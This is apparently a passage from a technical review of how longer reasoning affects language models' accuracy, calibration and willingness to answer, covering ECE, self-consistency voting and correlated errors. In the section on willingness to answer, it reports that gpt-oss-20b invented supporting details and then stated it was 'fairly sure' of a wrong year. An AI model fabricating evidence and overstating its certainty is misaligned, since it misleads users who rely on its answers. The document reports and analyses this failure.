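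*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) randomly assigned an instruction to reason at greater length. The instruction lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on questions designed to leave real uncertainty about the answer, but did not lower it on matched questions with definite answers. When the analysis instead used the number of steps the models wrote, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy, but only the random assignment supports a causal claim. The harm from the instruction was clear in three Qwen models, inconclusive in each of two frontier models, and reversed in Phi-3.5. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show what happened to the models' confidence.

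Inverse scaling is a fall in accuracy as test-time compute increases. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) cites earlier work by Gema and colleagues, who found it on tasks where longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken approach, as when a model works irrelevant numbers into what should be a simple count. Here too, one should compare the budgets that the experimenters set rather than the number of tokens the model used, because a model confused by a question tends to write more and to answer wrongly under any budget.

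Pushing a model past its natural stopping point can make its answers less certain. Althoubi reports that Ghosal and colleagues found the extra thinking lowers accuracy and spreads a model's answers over more alternatives, which would reduce the agreement rate. The calibration gains that Yoon and colleagues saw along the reasoning chain didn't reliably continue after an added "Wait", so most of the benefit may come before the model would have stopped on its own.

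### Stated confidence at higher effort

Mei and colleagues measured the stated confidence of two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning depth. They report in their abstract that reasoning models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but averaged over all five datasets, both accuracy and calibration improved.

The datasets differ in whether the extra reasoning produced more right answers. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high depth and ECE fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident in every confidence bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence must have risen by 10.8 − 5.5 = 5.3 points. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much.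 Confidence therefore probably rose on both GPQA and SimpleQA, but accuracy rose faster than confidence only on GPQA.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every depth. From low to high depth, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy is zero in every bin, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{conf}_b - 0| = \text{mean confidence}.$$

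With deeper reasoning, o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers, and Claude became 2 points more confident. Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper reasoning reinforces mistakes. But looking only at wrong answers leaves out all the questions that deeper reasoning got right, where higher confidence was justified. Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern.

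If a model's mean confidence on questions it still gets wrong rises by six or seven points when it thinks longer, that is weak evidence of worse calibration, because a rise of that size can occur while calibration stays perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, states 60% confidence each time, and gets 60 right. At high effort, it keeps those 60 and corrects 15 more. It states 90% on 50 questions, of which 45 are right, and 60% on the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its calibration is perfect at both settings, but its mean confidence on the 25 questions it gets wrong both times has risen from 60% to (5 × 90 + 20 × 60)/25 = 66%.

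The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it includes right answers as well as wrong ones. Mei and colleagues also pooled all the datasets and found that when models reasoned for longer, more answers fell between 90% and 95% confidence, but a smaller share of those were right. However, longer reasoning also made the models fail more often to answer in the requested format, especially on GPQA, so the answers at different reasoning depths don't come from exactly the same questions.

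In the published version, Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model's probabilities collapse onto the most likely line of reasoning, which raises confidence but not accuracy. They couldn't test this because they had no access to either model's token probabilities.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration worsens beyond a certain reasoning budget, but their numbers are unreliable. For Llama-3.1-8B answering directly, they report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 and an overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) of 0.493. These can't both be true of the same answers, because the gap can never exceed ECE. The gap halved to 0.245 when the prompt asked for the most thorough reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, while the reported gaps imply that mean confidence rose only from 95.4% to 98.4%. The test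 had 47 trick questions, and only 42% of the responses were usable.

In tests published in 2026, higher effort settings had mixed but mostly favourable results. In *ConfidenceBench*, the Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5 models improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). Higher accuracy may account for part of the gain.

*QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities as ranges that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from about 65% to 73%, still below the benchmark's lowest target of 80%. GPT-5.1 improved very little. For models that already do well, extra reasoning tended to narrow the ranges without making them more likely to contain the true value. A narrower range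 expresses more confidence, which is justified only if the range contains the true value at least as often as before.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. Calibration was often better afterwards, but on logic problems Sonnet's confidence moved further from its accuracy (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and became a poorer guide to which answers were right (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the confidence given before solving was a forecast rather than a judgment of a finished answer.

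### Confidence in a scientific claim

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varies a model's thinking budget in the finest steps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ends many sentences in its reports with a label showing how confident its scientists are: low, medium, high or very high. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 such sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them, with budgets from 0 to 24,576 thinking tokens. They scored the four levels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the scientists'.

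The model overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. When it guessed how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had graded the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, its overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

In this experiment, a small amount of reasoning led the model to treat scientific claims as better established than the specialists did, which could mislead a reader who asks it how settled a question is. This differs from overconfidence in the sense used so far, because the model never gave its confidence in its own guesses. A model that guesses "high" for a "medium" sentence has overestimated the scientists' confidence. But if it gives each guess a 45% chance of being right, and 45% of its guesses are right, it is well calibrated on average.

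Lacombe and colleagues attribute the bias to excessive reasoning, but 384 tokens is only about 300 words, and Zhao and colleagues found that the same model often can't finish its reasoning on such small budgets. In one example, they asked it for the amount of a bond in a 2006 court case. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model ran out of space to reason and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and confidently gave a wrong amount. Some of the change Lacombe and colleagues observed may therefore come from interrupted reasoning.

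Their results at large budgets also fit poorly with the idea that more thinking steadily makes things worse. On the climate sentences, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without thinking, 45.0% at the best small budget and 35.7% at 768 tokens. Accuracy slowly recovered beyond 8,192 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so the early gain of ten sentences could be chance. The drop at 768 tokens is larger, but that was the worst of many budgets tried, so chance may have exaggerated it. Lacombe and colleagues give percentages for the bias only up to 384 tokens, so it is unclear whether the bias kept growing or shrank again as accuracy recovered.

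### Willingness to answer

A model can also show confidence by answering a question instead of declining to. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without search access. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", then counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The step from no thinking to a little thinking was usually helpful. On SimpleQA, it had these effects:

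| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |

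With longer thinking, GPT-5 answered more questions and got a much larger share of them right. Qwen3-8B got no more right but declined two thirds of the questions instead of a fifth, which is in one sense better judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered more questions, and about the same share of their answers were wrong. The results aren't strictly comparable across models, because GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 weren't told to decline when unsure. When told to, both declined more than 80% of the questions.

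Further thinking, from low to high effort, increased wrong answers on SimpleQA by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model. Accuracy barely improved for most of the 14 models. For GPT-5 mini, a little thinking roughly halved the number of wrong answers, but a lot of thinking reversed more than a third of that reduction.

Nearly all the change came from how readily the models answered instead of refusing. Of the new wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave at high effort, 95.0% were to questions it had refused at low effort. Longer thinking reduced Grok-3 mini's wrong answers by 4.4 points, and 93.1% of the answers that were no longer wrong had become refusals. Longer thinking thus lowered the threshold for answering in gpt-oss-20b and raised it in Grok-3 mini, but did little to improve either model's knowledge. Using the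 extra computation for separate samples worked better. With self-consistency over 15 samples, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers was about 8 points lower than with a single sample, mostly because the vote produced refusals instead.

The reasoning traces suggest how a model might become confident enough to answer as it reasons. When asked what year someone received an honour, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details about a CV and a website, and then wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

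They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces. On SimpleQA, the eventual answer first came up 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer actually appeared about three times as many tokens in. The model also wrote much more after first mentioning the answer, which is consistent with confirmation bias but could also be genuine checking.

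### What more thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why thinking can't fix gaps in knowledge. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $M$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes while thinking, and $R$ its final answer. Without search or other tools, the model's only source of information about $A$ beyond the question is its training, so the information passes along a chain:

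$$A \to M \to T \to R.$$

By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about where it began. Writing $I(A; X \mid c)$ for the amount that $X$ reveals about the answer once one knows the question,

$$I(A; R \mid c) \le I(A; T \mid c) \le I(A; M \mid c).$$

For an arbitrary fact with $m$ equally likely answers, this puts a lower limit on the error rate:

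$$P(R \neq A \mid c) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; M \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, then $I(A; M \mid c) = 0$ and $m = 365$, and the formula says that the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (The true figure for a guess is 99.7%, so the limit is a loose one.)

The argument doesn't carry over to mathematics. Whether 2,491 is a prime number follows from the question alone, so fixing the question leaves no uncertainty about $A$. Every term in the inequality is zero, whether a model gets the answer wrong or works out that 2,491 is 47 × 53. Thinking still adds no information, but it makes information already in the question usable, which is enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. This distinction between adding information and making it usable may explain why deeper reasoning improved calibration on GPQA and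 harmed it on SimpleQA in the experiment by Mei and colleagues.

Factual questions can also need computation. FRAMES, another of the three sets, includes questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. A model may know both dates but still have to connect them. On this set, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% with minimal thinking to 64.9% at low effort. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish questions where a model lacks computation from those where it lacks information. Their theorem shows that a ceiling exists, but not how far below it a given model is. Accuracy was flat between low and high effort, which suggests that a few hundred tokens are often enough to reach the ceiling on these questions.

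The theorem also does not predict that confidence will rise. A model without the relevant fact could answer "I don't know" at every thinking budget. Zhao and colleagues present models' growing willingness to answer as an observation, not as a consequence of their theory.

If missing information is the problem, search should help where thinking doesn't. Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 89.3% of the IPCC's labels correctly when it could search the web, up from 48.7%. They conclude that the model mainly lacked evidence. But the labels come from public reports, where each one appears in brackets at the end of its sentence. Lacombe and colleagues don't describe any step to keep those reports out of the search results, so the model may have found the sentences with their labels attached.

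Zhao and colleagues provide a better test because they varied the amount of thinking both with and without search. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for facts that are hard to find. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

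## Why does the probability of an answer approach one after a chain of thought?

A reasoning model's chain of thought usually states or strongly suggests the answer before the model gives it. The answer token is then easy to predict, so its probability is close to one whether the answer is right or wrong. Most of the uncertainty is in which chain of thought the model writes.

Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. The overall probability that the model answers $a$ is an average over every chain it could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

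$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable and chooses answers based on their average probability across chains. The token probability after a single chain is only $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the chain that the model happened to write.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Sixty percent of the model's chains conclude A and 40% conclude B, and after each chain the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99. Its overall probability of answering A is

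$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598.$$

After one chain of thought, the token probability of the answer is 0.99, whether the chain ends in A or B. If A is correct, the model is right about 60% of the time, but its confidence is 99% even when it is wrong.

After a chain of thought that concludes A, the model answers A 99 times in 100, so 0.99 is an accurate prediction of its next word.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the model's answer is 0.97 bits before it writes anything and 0.08 bits after the chain of thought. Writing the chain therefore removes 0.89 bits of uncertainty about what the model will say, but a random choice between chains carries no information about which answer is true.

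A single word in the chain can largely determine the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) sampled many continuations from different points in a text and found that the distribution of final answers sometimes shifted dramatically at a single token. Signs of doubt may therefore be present in the middle of a chain but absent at the end. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that an answer can be very likely given a wrong line of reasoning, while improbable tokens earlier in that reasoning may signal the mistake.

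### Why confidence rises on average

For any chain $r$, the highest answer probability is at least as large as the probability of any particular answer $a'$. Averaging over chains gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\max_a P(a \mid q, r)\Bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[P(a' \mid q, r)\bigr] = P(a' \mid q).$$

This holds for every $a'$, including the model's overall favourite, so

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\max_a P(a \mid q, r)\Bigr] \ge \max_a P(a \mid q).$$

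This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. The two sides are equal only if the same answer is most probable after every chain. In the example, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.598. After a particular chain, the model's highest answer probability may be lower than it is overall, but the average over chains can't be lower.

The same inequality applies to people who receive real evidence. Suppose a doctor gives illness A a probability of 0.6 and illness B a probability of 0.4, then runs a test that is right 90% of the time for either illness. If the test points to A, her probability for A becomes 0.93. If it points to B, her probability for B becomes 0.86. Her average confidence in the likelier illness rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and so does her accuracy. The two match for any calibrated reasoner, whose probability for the top answer is the chance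 that it is right. In the example with two kinds of chain, confidence rises to 0.99 while 60% of the answers are right. This can happen because the mathematics doesn't require the text a model writes to be related to the truth.

The 0.598 in the example is the model's probability of answering A *when it reasons*. Its probability of A might be quite different if it had to answer immediately. Reasoning can improve accuracy by making more chains end in the right answer, which raises $P(a \mid q)$ for that answer. The inequality shows that the top probability after one chain overstates, on average, the model's overall preference. It doesn't show that token probability must be higher after reasoning than in a direct answer, so that comparison requires experiments.

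The overall probability can even be too low. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that a model whose 70% answers were right only 60% of the time could reduce its training loss by lowering those probabilities, provided it can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. A model usually can't tell this before working through a mathematics problem with a chain of thought, and in that setting the base models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, although many chains reached other answers. If A is right in the example, 0.598 is similarly too low for the majority answer, while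 0.99 is far too high for the answer from a single chain.

### Direct answers compared with step-by-step answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the change in confidence on MMLU, a test with more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. They asked seven models to reply with only the letter of an option, then asked again for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

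The probability of the answer rose in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for all questions and for the questions where a model chose the same option both times.

| Model | All questions: direct → reasoning | Same option both times: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
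| LLaMA3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Over all questions, ECE rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI, whose accuracy improved. The second column isolates the effect of confidence, because a model that picks the same option before and after reasoning has the same accuracy both times. On these questions ECE rose for every model, though by only 0.02 for GPT-4o. If LLaMA3.1-8B was overconfident at every confidence level after reasoning, its mean confidence on these questions rose by at least 15 points.

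The upper limit on probability would be enough to produce the larger rise for wrong answers, even if reasoning did not favour errors. Suppose a model gives its right answers an average probability of 0.90 and its wrong ones 0.70 when it answers directly, and gives both 0.98 after reasoning. Confidence has risen by 8 percentage points for right answers and by 28 for wrong ones, because the wrong ones started lower. The harm is that users lose the 20-point difference that could have warned them of an error.

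In the real data, some of the difference remains. One model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer about a moral scenario and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% when models reasoned correctly. In another example, a model was asked which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then chose it. That was the right option, and its probability was about 10 points higher than when the model answered directly. This rise is harder to explain by how well the answer follows from the reasoning, because the reasoning contradicted the answer. Fu and colleagues suggest that the general rise comes from predicting each token from the previous ones, but these are two selected examples, and the experiment didn't manipulate the reasoning text.

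Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem by accident in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had committed in advance to comparing token probabilities with stated confidence, then noticed that a chain ending in "the answer should be: C" biases the probability of C. They published the comparison anyway for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were worse calibrated in most cases. Several prompts capped the reasoning at 100 words, so the effect doesn't require a long chain.

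### Tests on later models

The seven models that Fu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith tested newer image-and-text models, including Qwen3-VL. When they prompted four ordinary models to reason, the ECE of token probability rose in 13 of 16 model-dataset pairs. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answering directly, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model built on the same base.

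| Image questions | Accuracy | ECE | Rank correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.061 → 0.228 | 0.40 → 0.03 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.199 → 0.341 | 0.40 → 0.10 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.485 → 0.433 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.214 → 0.189 | 0.28 → −0.05 |

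If a model gave every answer a probability of exactly one, its ECE would equal its error rate. The reasoning model's error rate was 0.228 on the breeds, 0.434 on MMMU-Pro-Vision and 0.197 on MathVista, and its measured ECE was within 0.01 of the error rate on all three. Token probability after reasoning was nearly constant, so ECE depended mainly on accuracy. On OK-VQA, ECE was further below the error rate (0.440), perhaps because the model can word an open answer in several ways and the probability is divided between them.

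Repetition of the answer explains the inflation better than the length of the trace does. In these experiments, the more often a trace mentioned the final answer, the higher the answer's probability, even among wrong answers, whereas longer traces were associated with lower token probability, even among answers of equal correctness.

To test whether the mentions cause the inflation, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA responses by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in which the trace contained the answer, blanked out every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 when the model answered directly and 0.141 after reasoning. Blanking the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since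 the answers didn't change, the mentions must have been hiding much of the information in the token probability.

On MathVista, blanking the answer helped much less (from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for direct answers). The steps of a calculation can determine its result without stating it, so blanking the result may leave the answer almost as predictable as before.

Welch and colleagues also followed the probability of the final answer through each MathVista trace. It rose at nearly the same rate in traces that ended rightly and wrongly. A rise of this kind is partly a product of looking back from the end, as one can see from a proof in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026). Let $f_t$ be the probability, after $t$ tokens, that a run will end correctly. Let $p_1(c)$ and $p_0(c)$ be the probabilities that the next token is $c$ in runs that do and don't end correctly, and let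 $m(c) = f_t\,p_1(c) + (1-f_t)\,p_0(c)$ be its overall probability. Bayes' rule gives $f_{t+1} = f_t\,p_1(c)/m(c)$. Among runs that end correctly,

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}] = f_t \sum_c \frac{p_1(c)^2}{m(c)} \ge f_t,$$

because the sum is never below one. The proof never uses the fact that the ending is correct. One could replace "ends correctly" with "ends in York", and the probability of York would rise on average along the runs that end in York. Over all runs together, the expected probability stays level, a property that matters later for telling evidence from rationalization. The probability of an answer forced partway through isn't quite the same as the probability that the full run will end there, but the lesson carries over: a steady rise towards the final answer doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

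Treating such a rise in probability as growing knowledge can lower accuracy. Some methods save computation by asking for a trial answer partway through the reasoning and stopping once its probability is high. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models are overconfident in these trial answers. On the MATH-500 problems, stopping on that probability alone gave the lowest accuracy of three stopping rules tested.

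### Observing a token and choosing it

So far, the high probability has been a correct prediction of what the model will write. But a model might also make a mistake about the world by treating its own words as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

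Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. When the model *observes* the expert opening box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1.$$

When the model *chooses* box 1 itself, without knowing where the prize is, the choice reveals nothing:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model trained only to continue the records doesn't make this distinction. It picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

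Repeating this mistake can make the model more and more certain. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms, and the expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 three times, arm 3's probability rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 0.98, even without counting payouts. Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations in which the model made this mistake but also counted payouts. In two of them, it settled mostly on a wrong arm. In three other simulations, the model treated its pulls as its own choices, and it settled on the best arm in all three.

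*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) applies the idea to language. A model with no information about who wrote a research paper may still guess "Maxwell" when asked. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so a model trained on their text will treat the name as evidence that Maxwell is right and give it a higher probability when repeating it. This resembles the trace in which gpt-oss-20b gave the year 2005 a higher probability without any new information.

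### How far this applies to chains of thought

The delusion requires that the writers of the training text knew something the model can't see. According to Ortega and colleagues, the difference between observing and choosing is small when the context already reveals that hidden information, and disappears when nothing is hidden. The theory fits the recall of an obscure fact well. It fits a calculation less well, because the answer follows from the question alone and a valid step is valid whoever wrote it. But even in a calculation, a model that accepts one of its own earlier steps without checking it is relying on its own competence as if it were that of the original writers.

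The theory also describes models trained only to predict other people's text, whereas developers train reasoning models on the models' own output. Douglas and colleagues show that such training can correct the mistake. Their small model learned to open a padlock by imitating experts who knew the code, and it predicted that its own guesses would work as often as the experts' moves. After further training on its own attempts, its predictions took account of how often it fails. A measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after). Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect on language models, but we can't conclude that from a padlock game.

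Even a model that does not treat its own words as proof would give an answer a probability near one after a chain of thought that names it. The near-certainty of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is therefore not evidence that it treats its own words as proof. Testing for that requires a judgment about whether the answer is true, and the results of such tests are mixed.

As the theory predicts, models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) became more confident in an earlier answer when they could see it, even without relevant new information. Welch and colleagues asked their models whether each answer was correct and found no systematic inflation in the probability of "yes" after reasoning. However, the expected calibration error (ECE) of this probability rose in all four ordinary models on OK-VQA, which tests knowledge, and fell in all four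 on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, which need more reasoning. Accuracy fell on OK-VQA and mostly rose on the other two, which accounts for much of this pattern, even though it also looks like what the theory predicts.

Models can also learn to use their own reasoning as a guide to whether they are right. *CALIBER* compared stated confidence before and after reasoning. Following calibration training, the change was substantially more positive for right answers than for wrong ones on every dataset tested. In the published examples, confidence fell when the reasoning had gone wrong.

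## What does agreement among many sampled answers show?

Agreement among sampled answers shows how often a model reaches the same answer when it reasons. It is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the model's most common answers tend to be right. After a single chain of thought, the token probability of the answer is inflated. Sampling many chains corrects this, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in most of them.

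### From one chain to many

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which counts the final answers of the sampled chains and ignores their reasoning. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, up from 56.5% with a single chain built from the most probable tokens. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

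The method relies on many lines of reasoning leading to the right answer, and on faulty ones leading to different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also found that the agreement rate was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty.

In the last section's example, 60% of a model's chains concluded A and 40% concluded B, and the token probability was 0.99 after either. If one samples 100 chains, about 60 will end in A. With $a_i$ as the answer from chain $i$, the share

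$$\hat P(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

estimates the model's overall probability of answering $a$, which no single chain can show.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) measured how much sampling helps with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled ten short answers to each of 270 questions, grouped them by meaning, and used the spread across groups as a measure of uncertainty. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the confidence the model stated when it answered without reasoning, but sampling used about 14 times as many tokens. When the model used a similar number of tokens on one chain of thought, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.72, and on factual questions it nearly matched sampling (0.84 against 0.89). A chain that considers several answers seems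 to provide some of the same information about uncertainty as sampling several times.

### More samples reduce only one kind of uncertainty

Suppose that B is the right answer in the example. Each sample is right with probability 0.4 and gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.6. With an odd number of samples $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{\,n-k}.$$

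The table compares this with a question where the right answer has the larger share.

| Samples | Vote is right if the right answer's share is 0.4 | Vote is right if its share is 0.6 | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.49 |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 0.15 |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 0.05 |

The agreement rate averages 0.65 with 11 samples and 0.60 with 101. The first figure is slightly too high because the rate counts whichever answer happens to lead. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to say, but they don't show whether it is true. On this question, the leading answer is sometimes right with 11 samples but almost always wrong with 101.

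Voting can still raise average accuracy. If the model is calibrated, the leading answer is right on 60% of the questions where its share is 0.6. On those questions, a single sample is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right nearly 60% of the time. Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer on 40% of these questions and raises it on the others. Confidence in the winning answer should be 60%, however many samples one draws.

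### Samples are not independent witnesses

The classical argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If we treat each sample in a 61–40 split as an independent voter who is right 60% of the time, the leading answer comes out $1.5^{21} \approx 5{,}000$ times as likely as its rival. That implies 99.98% confidence, when the calibrated figure is about 60%.

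The samples are independent in one sense, since no chain affects another. But they all come from the same model, so whatever misleads it on a question is likely to mislead it in most of the chains. If errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$ across questions, the variance of the mean of $N$ errors is $(1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$ times that of one error. The samples are then worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

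independent ones. As *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out in a study of competition mathematics, a correlation of 0.3 reduces eight attempts to 2.6 effective votes. Even infinitely many attempts would be worth only $1/\rho$, or 3.3. An obvious remedy is to give each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this didn't help.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of two samples on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, which makes 30 samples worth only 1.10 independent ones. Subtracting the model's average error on each question left almost no correlation (between −0.010 and 0.032). Averaging samples removed their random scatter but left the error they shared. Mistakes in the answer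 key don't explain the result, since dropping the 5.5% of questions that were suspect changed the average error by only about 5%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time (cited in Zhang, Tang and colleagues, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026).

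### How often is the most common answer wrong?

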